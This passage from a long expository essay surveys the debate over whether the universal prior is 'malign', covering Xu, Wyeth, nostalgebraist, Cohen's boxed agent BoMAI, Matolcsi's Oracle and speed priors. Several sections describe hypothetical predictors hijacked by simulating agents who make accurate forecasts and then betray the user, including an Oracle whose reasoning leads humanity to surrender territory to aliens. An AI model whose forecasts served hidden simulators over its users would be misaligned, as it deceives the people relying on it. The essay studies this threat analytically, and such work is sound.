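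The figure for the rules is the best supported. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have produced versions of the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the shortest because simulators can concentrate on predictors whose machine suits them. A friend of Xu's who writes such programs judged that the 6-byte version contains about four bytes of information. But a predictor whose machine resembles the 96-byte language would need about 720 more bits to specify the same world than one whose machine resembles the 6-byte language. Some other world might have a short description on that machine, but that would need a separate estimate.

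Xu's assumption that the starting pattern fits in an eight-by-eight square of cells is much more speculative. Xu mentions that ten cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever and that, in a variant of the game, twelve are enough for one that copies itself. But growth and copying are much simpler than intelligent life, and neither example shows that some pattern that fits in 64 cells leads to it.

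A range of 10 to 1,000 bytes spans 7,920 bits, so the simulators' weight at the low end is 2^7,920 times their weight at the high end. The 30 to 40 bits that Xu attributes to the choice of machine and the importance of the decision would not offset even the 80 bits at the low end.

Xu relies on the last row of the table to close the gap. By the time anyone uses the prior for an important decision, the observations show that the world has observers, that they have discovered the universal prior, and that they are about to act on it with a particular machine. Xu guesses that this information amounts to at least a megabyte. Any surviving program would then be at least a million bytes long, which is more than enough to describe a world of interested simulators. Xu admits that this reasoning is to some extent backwards.

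The megabyte seems to measure the observations and not the shortest program that prints them. The difference matters because Z includes our own stream, so log₂(1/Z) cannot exceed the length of the direct program. If that program is short, the update is small. As a rough check, the observable universe contains about 10^185 of the smallest volumes that physicists consider meaningful, and about 10^61 of the shortest such intervals have passed since its beginning. An address for one volume at one moment therefore takes about 820 bits. Suppose that the laws and starting conditions take another 500 bits, and that 2,000 bits are enough for a rule that follows a camera and turns its state into data. The direct program then has about 3,300 bits. (This ignores any bits needed to record chance events in the world's history.)

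With Xu's central figure of 128 bits, the simulators could lead by as much as 3,200 bits, but with a figure of 8,000 bits they would trail by at least 4,700. So the estimates do not establish which hypothesis has more weight, even if the assumptions about the camera are roughly right. A later review below Xu's essay similarly complains that none of the essay's objections and replies addresses how many worlds full of agents there are among programs up to some length, or how many users of the universal prior.

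### Whether the simulators can control the output

Agents appear late in the history of a world, but a simple reading rule might start at the first tick. By the time anyone in the Game of Life could control a cell, a program that reads that cell would already have printed a long string of useless bits and lost its weight. In our world, most places that a simple rule might pick out are too far away for us to reach. According to Xu, Christiano replies that the direct program has the same difficulty, because it must also start reading at a late and particular time to predict someone's typing.

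The difficulty may even be smaller for the simulators, because they can prepare a message for a time that is easy to describe, whereas nobody arranged for a camera on Earth to be switched on at such a time. A very large number can have a short description, so a rule that starts at tick 10^100 is hardly longer than one that starts at tick zero. However, the simulators' world must still be habitable by then. Wyeth also credits the researcher Abram Demski with noticing that the late times at which the simulations run may take many bits to specify.

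Speed is another obstacle, because the shortest rule might read a cell at every tick, and no machine inside the Game of Life could simulate the Earth that fast. Xu answers that the agents could finish the simulation first and broadcast the stored results later. If the laws of their world prevent them from setting a cell freely at every tick, they would have to use the simplest place they can control, even if the rule for reading it is longer.

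The inhabitants also never learn whether they are writing in the right place. Nothing the program prints affects their world, so they cannot test and improve their guesses and can only cover many rules at once. If the rules they cover have a thousandth of the total weight of all reading rules, they lose ten bits. That loss is significant, but the rules that read a camera's output may have a far smaller share of the weight if its builders gave no thought to reading rules.

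### Cost and competing simulators

The universal prior does not penalize running time, but the simulators would still have to simulate many worlds to find out where anyone uses a universal prior, and they could use that computing power for other things they value. Xu replies that most of the computation required is fixed, regardless of how many worlds they try to influence, and that they might influence many. Inhabitants of a world with abundant computing power might also find smaller worlds easy to simulate. They would need more computing power if a prediction depended on the exact history of the target world, because they would have to reproduce that history in detail.

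A more basic difficulty is that nobody inside a computable world, whether simulator or simulated, can compute the universal prior. nostalgebraist therefore finds it unclear what it means for simulators to search for worlds where people use it. The natural answer is that they would look for people who use an approximation. The argument then concerns the weights that approximation assigns, and a limit on running time may exclude the simulators' world altogether.

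Many groups of simulators with different goals might also cancel out one another's influence and, foreseeing this, not try to exert any. Xu gives two replies. First, weights fall exponentially with program length, so for any given machine a single simple world may have most of the influence. Second, if 100 worlds had equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1%, so usually only one or two would act at a time. This restraint would reduce each world's influence by about seven bits. Whether the simulators could settle on this arrangement, or bargain for a common aim, depends on contested questions in decision theory.

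Even perfect cancellation would not restore the ordinary forecast. Suppose simulators hold 99% of the weight, half of them write 0 and half write 1, and the probability of a 1 under ordinary physics is 99%. The combined forecast then puts the probability of a 1 at about 50%. The objection therefore works only if cancellation discourages the simulators from intervening.

Xu also raises a point about symmetry. If every civilisation considers the universal prior unsafe and refuses to use it, simulators have nobody to influence and no reason to spend resources trying. But this protects only a world whose inhabitants do refuse, and a civilisation with enormous computing power might start to rely on a close approximation to it before recognising the danger.

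### Whether a later betrayal makes the program longer

A program that predicts correctly for N bits and then goes wrong, like Switch, seems bound to be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. Xu answers that the simulators' program contains no instruction to go wrong, because the inhabitants of the world it runs adopt the plan themselves. Their decision follows from that world's laws and starting state, as the shutdown does in Small world.

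This reply answers the objection as stated, but it doesn't show that a betrayal is likely at any given moment. Other simple worlds may contain agents who make accurate predictions indefinitely, perhaps because they value accuracy or never find a decision worth influencing. If these accurate predictors have 999 times the weight of the agents who would falsify the next prediction, the probability of a false prediction is about 0.1%, even if simulators have nearly all the posterior weight.

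In a review of Xu's essay, the researcher John Wentworth objected that the error bound guarantees that simulators who keep predicting wrongly in a computable world will lose their influence. He added that the guarantee does not apply if the world reacts to the predictions, because the universal prior is uncomputable and a world whose events depend on its output is therefore uncomputable too. Wentworth concluded that the trouble comes from particular environments and not merely from having malign agents among the hypotheses. Someone replied that simulators could confine their errors to important decisions on which nobody gets feedback.

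### Why Wyeth changed his mind

In January 2025 Wyeth rejected the argument. He complained that its supporters had proved no theorems, and that people's intuitions about the universal prior are often wrong. He thought that being inside Adversaria made the hypothesis longer without explaining any more observations. He also thought that Predictoria could not anticipate the interventions, since different simulators might act at different times and in different directions. These objections reflected a more general view, described in his later essay, that if the best available prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, we should take the possibility seriously too, and that calling this an attack is misleading.

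By April he considered the argument plausible, after talking with several researchers at a conference. He particularly credits Sam Eisenstat. He was persuaded because the universal prior does not favor hypotheses in which the data reach a predictor running on a computer. Under the prior, the observations could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. A direct program therefore needs bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. The simulators' program gets most of this information without extra bits, because simulators care only about worlds with decision makers.

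Human reasoners would not count this in the simulators' favour. We already know that anything that draws conclusions about our universe is a physical part of it, so we need no explanation of why our data come from a reasoner's sensors. Under the universal prior, that fact is a coincidence, and any hypothesis that explains it gains weight. If only one in a billion easily specified places supplies data to a reasoner, the gain is about 30 bits.

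Wyeth compares this with an argument for the existence of God. Someone who thinks the mind is separate from the physical world might find it remarkable that he is a thinking being and not a rock, and infer that another thinking being made the world with him in mind. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher whose review appears below Xu's essay, illustrates the same bias with a story about a powerful being whom wizards summon to save their world. The being asks why it is itself and not a milkmaid, and concludes that simulators must have singled it out. The milkmaid has much less reason to think so, since few simulators would want to influence her. Two observers in the same world can therefore reach different conclusions about whether it is a simulation.

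Kosoy traces the problem to "bridge rules", the parts of a hypothesis that connect its physics to one observer's data, such as the pointer in Dai's formula. She favours a framework without bridge rules, called infra-Bayesian physicalism, and says that under it, malign hypotheses lose their astronomical advantage but do not disappear. Another commenter agrees that the framework removes one advantage but doubts that this solves the problem, because simulators would still benefit from concentrating on decisions they can influence.

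Wyeth still sees many obstacles. Adversaria must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there, probably quite early. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other possible worlds, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. They need enough computing power to run the simulations, and they may have to coordinate with simulators in other worlds whom they can hardly reason about. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, since otherwise the simulators in Adversaria would have to run far more simulations to include it. Predictoria's inhabitants must also work out what those simulators want, even though they can only approximate the universal prior.

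Suppose that five of these demands, apart from simplicity, each hold for one simple world in a thousand, independently of the others. Together they add about 50 bits to A. That would outweigh a lead of 30 bits for the simulators, as in the modified version of Dai's example, but barely reduce a lead of 3,000. Wyeth leans towards a small initial lead. He argues that pointing to our planet and its predictor might not take many more bits than describing Adversaria's physics, and he expects the simulators to lose weight as observations accumulate. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he is unsure whether the question has any practical relevance to AI alignment.

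## Whether a computation limit removes the simulating worlds

The estimates for the malign prior argument put no limit on how long a program can run. A program needs a vast number of steps to compute a whole world up to the point where life evolves and the inhabitants simulate somebody else's world, so a time limit or a penalty on running time should count against it more than against almost any other program. Wyeth allows for this in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, noting that any robot we could build would have to use an approximation to the universal prior, and that the argument may or may not apply to that approximation.

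Hardly anyone disputes that a tight enough computation limit excludes a fully simulated world. People disagree about the programs that remain. A fast program might reason about simulators without simulating anything, and its forecasts could go wrong in the same way.

### Agents who cannot model the prior that selects them

nostalgebraist's objection starts from the point that agents in a computable world cannot compute the universal prior, so those in Adversaria can simulate only worlds whose inhabitants use some computable substitute. To profit from this, the agents have to work out what effect they want to have on the prior that people use, and what they write has to have that effect. nostalgebraist argues that they can do one or the other, but not both for the same prior.

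The agents affect the universal prior because their program is short and the universal prior ignores running time. But they cannot work out what it predicts or simulate anyone who consults it. They can run a practical substitute, but people adopt a substitute to get answers in a reasonable time, so it has to penalise slow programs somehow. A sensible designer might even choose a speed prior, so that if she had to stop early, she would mostly skip slow programs. Such a prior would give very little weight to Adversaria's program, which spends most of its time on galaxies that play no part in the plan.

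Nesting makes the agents' position worse. Adversaria can influence a substitute only if the substitute runs Adversaria's program. The agents' world then contains a simulation of Predictoria, which contains a predictor, which runs the agents' world again, and so on. Each copy runs more slowly than the world around it because the outer world has other things to compute. Suppose a copy runs a million times slower. When the agents reach tick 10^18 of their own world, the copy has only reached tick 10^12. If they see the predictor read a bit from the copy at that tick, they can no longer choose the bit, because tick 10^12 of their own history passed long ago.

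The agents might extrapolate instead. nostalgebraist grants that they could guess a predictor will keep reading from a place it has read before. Deciding what to write there would be much harder, because they would have to forecast events in the predictor's world over an extremely long period.

A hard time limit leaves the agents with far less computation than the predictor uses. In the earlier example of cut-off induction, the whole calculation takes about 10^39 steps, but each program gets only 10^9. An agent inside one of those programs therefore has at most 10^−30 of the computation it would need to reproduce the predictor exactly.

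nostalgebraist suspects that a more general principle lies behind these difficulties. If one candidate in a search understood the whole search well enough to steer it, whoever runs the search could discard the other candidates and consult that one. He immediately qualifies this, because approximate knowledge might be enough for steering. The malign prior argument therefore needs a gap between the computation required to use a prior and the computation required to understand it well enough to control it. Such a gap may exist, but he complains that presentations of the argument take it for granted.

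### Whether the idealised case is a reliable guide

One commenter replied that theorists routinely work out an idealised case first and correct for the differences later. Computer scientists, for example, predict running times from the worst case and learn when that is too pessimistic. We could likewise assume that the agents approximate the universal prior well, without knowing how they do it.

nostalgebraist answered with a distinction from applied mathematics. Physicists often solve a simple problem and then add a complication of some small size ε. In a regular perturbation problem, the solution for a small ε is close to the solution for ε = 0. In a singular one, it differs in kind, however small ε is. The equation εx² + x = 1 is a simple example. With ε = 0 its only solution is x = 1, but with ε = 0.01 it has two, about 0.99 and −101, and the second moves further away as ε shrinks. nostalgebraist's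 own example is the thin boundary layer of air around an aircraft's wing. It fills almost none of the surrounding space, but nobody can predict the forces on the wing without it.

nostalgebraist thinks the malign prior argument is probably singular. If agents could compute the universal prior exactly, the prior inside their world would be the same as the one outside, and one consistent solution would describe both. But an approximation inside their world differs from the prior outside. The worlds included in that approximation may contain coarser approximations, whose worlds contain coarser ones still, and the behaviour of the outermost predictor depends on the whole series. The errors may fade with depth or grow until the deeper levels no longer resemble the first. He does not claim to know which, but the idealised argument leaves this question out.

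The commenter accepted that this was the crux but guessed, without much confidence, that the problem was regular. A chess program faces a similar regress, because it has to consider an opponent who is considering the program's replies, and it plays quite well even if it assumes random moves beyond a certain depth. That example is encouraging, but programmers can test the assumption by playing games, while the agents in Adversaria get no such feedback.

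The commenter also mentioned reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. They avoid contradictions by answering some questions at random. Another participant objected that this randomness could destroy the agents' message. If the agents ask what they will write and then write the opposite, the only consistent answer is a fair coin toss, so the message is noise. If they write whatever the oracle predicts, many answers are consistent, and the theory does not specify which one the oracle gives. The first commenter replied that the oracle could still convey a lot of information. For example, if only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, it has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. Nobody in the discussion had a formal model of the agents' situation, so it is hard to say which case is closer to it.

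### How much an agent needs to know

People often influence a process they could not reproduce. The same commenter imagined ten experts recruited to advise a government. One of them can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and where the other nine are weak, without setting up a copy of the government. A critic pointed out that the other nine can do the same, so each expert has to reason about all the others. The commenter answered that this is an ordinary game in which all players move at once, and that some players are better at it than others.

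Another participant suggested a case in which the regress disappears. Several people have to find the volume of a pyramid, and each receives different measurements. Anyone who is good at geometry can work out which of the others have enough information, without modelling their thoughts. Agents might reason in the same way about which kinds of world are common, what their inhabitants want and what follows from that. The participant called this speculative, and it depends on everyone being equally good at the problem, because otherwise they would have to predict each other's mistakes.

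The commenter's point about efficiency matters more for a bounded prior. An agent inside a hypothesis has to predict well with only the computation the inductor gives that hypothesis. If the inductor wastes computation, a more efficient reasoner inside a hypothesis can predict better. Cut-off induction, which tries every program, is extremely wasteful. If the inductor were maximally efficient, no agent could predict better than the ordinary hypotheses already do. The commenter conceded this but noted that the algorithms people build are not usually optimal.

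The converse covers only the agent's accuracy. An agent that is only as accurate as the best ordinary program can still get more weight because its description is shorter, as the simulators' program was supposed to under the unbounded prior. An efficient inductor therefore also has to avoid giving much weight to short programs that predict no better than long ones.

Another commenter tried to show that Christiano was wrong and ended up agreeing with him, but only about predictors with enormous computing power. A user with as little computing power as we have could never finish running a program containing intelligent life, so such programs would contribute nothing.

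nostalgebraist also asked whom the agents would deceive. If everyone lives in a computable world and wonders which one it is, then anyone who might manipulate others is also a possible victim. Agents who expect others to reason as they do would be spending scarce computation to bring about a situation that is worse for all of them. One participant largely agreed but thought that some worlds might contain powerful agents naive enough to trust such a prior, which would give the manipulators somebody to deceive.

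### Cohen's agent and its speed prior

In 2019 Michael Cohen discussed his proposed agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), with Wei Dai and Paul Christiano. BoMAI answers a human operator's questions in a series of separate episodes. Its prior gives a world-model less weight the longer its description is and the more computation steps it may take in each episode. A parameter β sets the penalty for steps, and a smaller β means a larger penalty. Cohen claimed that, under stated assumptions, BoMAI would eventually be benign if β was small enough, because malign world-models would get less weight than benign ones that made the same predictions with less computation.

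Cohen compared algorithm A, which predicts the operator's behaviour efficiently, with algorithm B, which simulates aliens who decide to run A and, at some point, to betray the user. B does everything A does and more, so it must be slower. Dai replied that B might still be shorter, because writing out A in full could take many more bits than describing a simple world where somebody has a reason to invent it. He compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence that wants to travel there, because a list of solutions to every problem on the way would be far longer.

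Whether A or B gets more weight depends on how the prior penalizes running time. Suppose B is 200 bits shorter than A and takes twice as many steps. Under S_Kt, the speed prior that divides a program's weight by its running time, doubling the steps adds one bit to the penalty, so B leads by 199 bits. Suppose instead that the penalty is one bit per million steps. If A takes a billion steps, B's penalty is 1,000 bits larger than A's, so A leads by 800 bits. If A takes only ten million steps, B's penalty is ten bits larger, so B leads by 190 bits. A smaller β increases the penalty per step, and a large enough penalty would put A ahead in this case too.

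Dai noticed that no value of β excludes slow models permanently. BoMAI penalizes a model once for the number of steps it may use per episode, but a more accurate model gains weight in every episode. The most accurate model therefore eventually dominates, and for a quantum world like ours, that model may take exponential time to run. Cohen answered that speed has to outweigh brevity only when two models are equally accurate, and does not have to outweigh accuracy. His proof uses a single β for all models. He also expected BoMAI to become useful long before it considered exact models of physics. The best model available within a fixed number of steps could then replace the true one in the proof.

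They also disagreed about how much slower a prediction algorithm becomes when simulated agents run it. Cohen was 75% confident that evolving life inside a simulated world causes an extreme slowdown, and 97% confident that running an algorithm on a simulated machine at least doubles its running time. Christiano replied that a small bug in the program for the agents' physics could let them run code directly on the outer machine at full speed, while adding hardly any length to the program. But in BoMAI's prior, each world-model is a separate Turing machine with its own fixed rules, so there is no general-purpose outer machine for the agents to use. Dai suggested that the program could contain the most important routines from the start, and Christiano thought that including the innermost part of one loop would avoid almost all of the slowdown. Cohen objected that every added routine makes the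 program longer. Once it contains all of them, it is an accurate predictor with a betrayal added, and the same predictor without the betrayal is shorter.

### Whether a fast world can model a richer one

A world that needs little enough computation to withstand a penalty on running time may have much less computing power than ours. Dai observed that its inhabitants might need to do the equivalent of our physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience with those limited resources. He and Christiano thought such research would give the inhabitants an advantage over a speed prior.

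Suppose the exact laws of our physics take n bits to specify, and a fast approximation that uses many special methods takes N bits, where N is much larger than n. A program that contains the approximation must include all N bits. Agents who know the exact laws can derive the approximation themselves, so the program that produces them only has to specify the laws and whatever gives rise to the agents. If n is 500, N is 5,000 and the agents take another 300 bits, the program that produces the agents is 4,200 bits shorter. Under S_Kt, no realistic difference in speed would offset that.

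Cohen answered that a speed prior already includes this kind of reasoning without any aliens, because one of its programs can contain the exact laws and search for a good, fast approximation. Christiano agreed that such a program needs only slightly more than n bits, but said a blind search would be far too slow to keep much weight. He asked for a concrete search method that no goal-directed reasoner could beat by being both faster and at least as short. Cohen had no complete example but expected powerful methods such as heuristic search to have short descriptions.

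Christiano and Dai seem right that a reasoner can be much shorter than the approximation it discovers, and a penalty on computation time does not change this. They gave less reason to think that the shortest such reasoner would have goals that conflict with the user's. Christiano thought a steep enough penalty might exclude every reasoner, for example one based on circuit size, under which each step of computation lengthens the description. He left open whether even that would avoid all the problems.

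Dai also doubted that anyone could find a value of β that was both safe and useful. If β is too small, BoMAI's favoured model copies random bits. Raising β makes the agent more intelligent but may eventually make it unsafe. Cohen suggested fixing β at a safe value, waiting for a long record to accumulate, and then excluding models that use less than a minimum amount of computation. This minimum would rise until the answers reached human level. The proposal is safe only if malign models are slower than the corresponding benign ones by at least a constant factor, the assumption that Dai and Christiano had been questioning.

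### A bit budget for a reasoner that simulates nothing

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, an online essay, extends the argument to a case without simulated agents. It describes aliens who build "zoos", real planets resembling the Earth where they control what an inductor observes. A speed prior penalises a program that has to compute the aliens' universe to produce one of these planets. According to the essay, this penalty will probably fail, because a program that reasons abstractly about the probability that the Earth is in a zoo could be both short and fast. It might, for instance, state the laws of physics and then apply a general method for estimating facts that it lacks the time to compute.

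An example with invented numbers shows which limits distinguish the two kinds of program. "Simulator world" is 900 bits long and takes 10^130 steps, because it computes one world in full and then another inside it. "Reasoner" is 1,100 bits long and takes 10^20 steps. It contains the laws of physics and a method of inference, and uses them to work out what simulators would want. "Shortcut" is the 1,300-bit predictor that takes 10^15 steps. All three have predicted the data equally well so far. The table gives their total penalties in bits.

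| Limit or charge | Simulator world | Reasoner | Shortcut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 1,100 | 1,300 | Simulator world leads by 200 |
| S_Kt | 1,332 | 1,166 | 1,350 | Reasoner leads by 166 |
| T = 10^30 | Excluded | 1,100 | 1,300 | Reasoner leads by 200 |
| T = 10^18 | Excluded | Excluded | 1,300 | Only Shortcut remains |
| One bit per 10^17 steps | About 10^113 | 2,100 | 1,300 | Shortcut leads by 800 |

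Any hard limit from 10^20 steps up to just below 10^130 excludes Simulator world and keeps Reasoner. S_Kt also favours Reasoner over Shortcut, since Reasoner is 200 bits shorter and its extra running time adds only about 17 bits. Only a limit below 10^20 steps or a heavy penalty per step would exclude Reasoner, and either would also exclude ordinary programs that discover things by careful inference.

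Reasoner is a threat only if thinking about simulators changes its forecasts. If considering simulators takes d extra bits, a version with the same physics and method of inference that ignores them has 2^d times as much weight. With d = 10, Reasoner has about 0.1% of the two versions' combined weight. But a general method of inference might lead Reasoner to consider simulators without any special instruction, and then the other version needs extra bits for an instruction to ignore them. If that instruction takes ten bits, Reasoner has about 99.9% of the combined weight.

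Penalizing running time has little effect on these odds. Even if thinking about simulators doubled the running time, S_Kt would add only one bit to Reasoner's penalty. So once the limit has removed the simulated worlds, the outcome depends mostly on d, and none of the arguments in these discussions gives a reliable estimate of d.

A commenter on the essay doubted that abstract reasoning could replace simulation, because Reasoner would have to simulate the aliens to predict what they would make the inductor observe. This is a good objection if Reasoner has to print an exact message, but a much weaker one if it only has to give odds on a yes-or-no question, since a rough idea of what the aliens want is enough to shift the odds.

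### Ordinary reasoning that reaches the same conclusion

An early commenter on Christiano's 2016 post argued that the problem was worse than he believed, because it would affect most realistic AI systems, not only exotic ones that use a universal prior. A realistic system has to reason abstractly about its environment, which is more complex than the system itself and so can't be simulated in full. If it finds a compelling reason to think some alien superintelligence wants to simulate it, it should conclude that it is probably in that simulation. The commenter thought a rational human would have to conclude the same.

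David Matolcsi (2024) develops this idea in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*. He imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity is in a territorial dispute with neighbouring aliens and asks the Oracle how likely humanity's President is to approve of the outcome in ten years if humanity goes to war, and how likely if it gives in to the aliens' demands. On any normal calculation, war is the better choice.

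The Oracle then considers whether it is in a simulation. Simulating only an Oracle and its observations at a pivotal moment takes little computation, so there may be millions of such simulations for every real case. A likely motive for running them is to influence real Oracles that reason this way. The Oracle concludes that the aliens' values are probably more common among the simulators than human values. It therefore expects the simulators to show it an approving President if humanity gives in and a disapproving one if humanity fights. It predicts more approval for giving in, and humanity surrenders the territory.

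Suppose that in the real world, the President has a 90% chance of approving of war and a 20% chance of approving of giving in. In a simulation, the chances are 40% for war and 60% for giving in. If the Oracle assigns a 90% probability to being in a simulation, it predicts a 45% chance of approval after war and a 56% chance after giving in. Giving in has the higher predicted chance of approval whenever the probability of being in a simulation exceeds about 78%.

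The Oracle in this story does not have to compute a universal prior. Matolcsi introduces one only because an infinite universe contains infinitely many copies of each situation, so the Oracle needs some way to weight them, such as the universal prior. Under this prior, simulators gain influence through short descriptions, whereas in the finite version they gain it by running many simulations. Matolcsi regards the prior's uncomputability as basically irrelevant, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and the Oracle needs only reasonable guesses about them. This avoids nostalgebraist's difficulty about a prior that the agents cannot model, because the simulators have to understand only how an Oracle reasons.

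It still faces the difficulty of knowing what the simulators want. One critic of the post argued that being in a simulation is, on its own, equally good evidence for almost any set of values, and that more computation would not help. Matolcsi accepted that this part was speculative, but thought that a superintelligent system could learn something about the simulators' values and that any amount, however small, would be enough.

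A small amount of information about the simulators is enough to reverse the order only if the Oracle is already nearly certain that it is in a simulation. If the simulated figures are 49% for war and 51% for giving in, the order reverses only when the probability of being in a simulation exceeds about 97%. With a million simulations for every real case, a difference of one ten-thousandth of a percentage point between the two figures would be enough.

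Wyeth, who still rejected Christiano's argument at the time, also rejected this version. But he welcomed it because it made clear that the original had never rested on reliable calculations. Matolcsi said that his own argument probably has no practical importance in the near or intermediate term.

A limit on running time does not block the Oracle's reasoning, because the Oracle never runs a simulation. The timing objection also applies here, since the Oracle expects no interference before the pivotal decision and its record may therefore be perfect until then.

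## Strange hypotheses that a resource limit makes more probable

A limit on computation can make strange hypotheses more probable than ordinary ones, because a strange world sometimes takes less computation than the world that physics describes. Whether anyone should believe in such a world depends on the reason for the limit.

### A belief about the world or a shortage of means

Suppose Anna and Ben use the same prior, which gives no weight to programs that take more than 10^15 steps. Anna chose it because she believes that the process behind her data takes little computation. Ben chose it because his computer can't run anything slower. Their posteriors and forecasts are identical. But if asked how likely it is that a slower process produced the data, Anna would say it's impossible, while Ben may well say it's almost certain, since his computer's limit isn't evidence about the process.

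*Efficient Induction* considers two reasons for a resource limit. One is the extended Church–Turing thesis, according to which some program can compute the universe in polynomial time. The other is that we cannot draw predictions from hypotheses we cannot run, so we may as well discard them. This second reason depends on what we can compute, so it would apply equally in a universe that took enormous resources to compute.

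Schmidhuber argues for Anna's position. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* he imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible universe and would sensibly use the fastest method. An observer in one of these universes should expect the programmer to be less willing to run computations that need more resources. In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he compares the world to the files on a computer. Most of them took microseconds to generate, and very few took days. Both arguments assume that something with limited resources computes the world, which is most of what Anna needs to establish.

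Sterkenburg quotes a quip by the statistician Mark Schervish that nature, as far as Schervish knows, does not share statisticians' computability restrictions. The point applies even more strongly to limits on running time. Charlie Steiner writes in *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* that a time limit "isn't really a Bayesian restriction", because we don't know that the true program is among those we can search.

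Ben should therefore treat his posterior as conditional on his class containing the true process, which he may not believe. Suppose he thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that it does, and his posterior gives 99% to some disaster. That contributes only about 0.1 percentage points to his overall probability of the disaster. The rest must come from his judgement of how well the surviving programs imitate the processes he excluded. He can also change the limit to check whether the forecast depends on his equipment.

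### When the true process is outside the class

Ben's situation is the normal one. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* cites an estimate that our universe permits at most 10^51 operations per second for each kilogram of matter. At that rate, a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 3 × 10^58 steps in a year. World, the program that takes 10^120 steps to compute our universe in the earlier example, would need more than 10^61 years on that computer, so any practical time limit excludes it.

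Under this kind of misspecification, the weight goes to the surviving programs that have predicted best for their length, as it did to Small world. After a long record of observations, it usually goes to the most accurate surviving program, even if that program is false.

A false program can fit past data closely and still extrapolate badly. Suppose a dish starts with 1,000 bacteria that at first double every hour, and the food supports at most a billion. A program that keeps doubling the count leaves out the food limit. If growth slows smoothly as the food runs short, the program's count is only 0.1% too high after ten hours. After 30 hours, its count is about a trillion, a thousand times more than the food can support.

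A posterior can be confident even when every surviving program is false, because it only compares those programs with one another. If two false programs remain and one incurs 0.01 bits more log loss per observation, the odds reach 2^100 to 1 in favor of the other after 10,000 observations.

The updating rule doesn't enlarge the class either. A commenter on *Efficient Induction* points out that people who had never met the Ackermann function could have built a general prior from primitive recursive functions alone. They would have had to widen it after finding that a human can calculate a function outside that class. People who expected ordinary circuits to simulate nature efficiently had to make a similar revision because of quantum physics. In both cases, people find the problem by comparing the class with the world.

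### Coarse-grained models

As a remedy, Steiner proposes looking for a coarse-grained version of the true program instead of the true program itself. A coarse-grained version is a simple program that predicts some properties of a complicated one. He gives the example of two cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to fixed rules. The simple automaton tracks only whether regions of the complicated one have the same or different densities of black and white cells. The pattern "same, different, same" always becomes "different, different, different", although many detailed arrangements of cells fit each description.

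The coarse rule in that example never fails, but Steiner argues that a rule that holds for most detailed arrangements can also beat chance if we don't know the exact arrangement. Suppose a coarse rule predicts a yes-or-no property correctly 95% of the time and assigns each of its answers a 95% probability. It loses an average of 0.29 bits per prediction, compared with one bit for guessing. After about 1,400 predictions, it has saved enough bits to offset the length of a 1,000-bit program for the rule.

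A predictor that uses such a rule has to tolerate errors about the past. Steiner suggests describing the things we want to ignore as noise, then choosing the model of the rest that makes the data most probable once the noise is added. One commenter argues that this matters more under a resource limit, because a bounded predictor that uses its capacity on irrelevant details has less left for the relevant ones, while the unbounded universal prior can learn every detail of the record.

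Steiner also draws on probably approximately correct learning, a theory that guarantees good performance without assuming that the true hypothesis is in the class being considered. For programs of 100 bits, by a standard bound, about 373,000 random examples are enough to estimate every program's error rate to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence. The program that fits the examples best is then at most two percentage points worse than the best in the class. The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the examples. Steiner notes that random samples differ from a time series, which matters here because a hypothesis about the end of the world concerns a future unlike any of the examples.

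Coarse-graining is a good remedy when a program succeeds because it reflects part of the true process, as the bacteria model does for the first ten hours. But a score based on length and past accuracy cannot distinguish a program that will keep reflecting the process from one that, like Small world, merely resembled it for a while.

### A world that stops at the step limit

Suppose a predictor allows each program 10^9 steps in total and the leading programs use 1,000 steps per bit, so they all stop printing after a million bits. If those programs hold 90% of the weight, while programs with 8% print a 1 next and programs with 2% print a 0, the predictor's designer has to decide how to treat the 90% on programs that print nothing.

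The universal prior has similar gaps, because some programs run forever without printing another bit. The philosopher Sven Neth describes two ways to treat these gaps in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). The first is to interpret the missing weight as the probability that the data end there, which in this example gives a 90% chance of the end of the world. The second is to rescale the remaining weight, which gives an 80% chance of a 1 and a 20% chance of a 0.

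Sterkenburg objects to the first interpretation. People call binary prediction universal because any problem can be encoded as a sequence of bits, so the sequence should be able to encode the end of the universe too. Rescaling avoids the false alarm, but it multiplies every surviving program's share by ten without any observation in that program's favour. If the fastest surviving programs are strange hypotheses, they may now have the largest share.

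Ben can check that this predicted end of the world comes from his resource limit by doubling the limit. The leading programs then run for two million bits, and the predicted end moves to a later date. Anna can't dismiss the prediction this way, because if she believes that nothing in the world takes more than 10^9 steps, she should expect the world to stop.

A speed prior gives the universe a declining chance of survival instead of a fixed end date. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) predicts that the universe will not get many times older than it is now, because the probability that it lasts 2^n times its current age is at most 2^−n. This bound holds because probability halves with each phase of FAST. For a universe 13.8 billion years old, the chance of reaching 27.6 billion years is at most one half, and of reaching 14 trillion, at most 1 in 1,024.

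The calculation assumes that each further year takes about as much computation as each past year. If the total work grew with the square of the universe's age, doubling the age would quadruple the work, and the ceiling would fall to a quarter. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* mentions the opposite case, in which the early history was much harder to compute than what follows.

Even someone who accepts the speed prior as a belief has little reason to change plans. If the universe's chance of survival equals Schmidhuber's upper bound, the probability that it ends in the next year is about 1 in 14 billion. A hard resource limit would be more worrying if the universe were going to reach it soon.

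### A world computed only where somebody looks

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, considers a photon sent into empty space. The expansion of the universe eventually carries the photon so far away that it can never affect the sender again. He asks whether we should believe that it then disappears.

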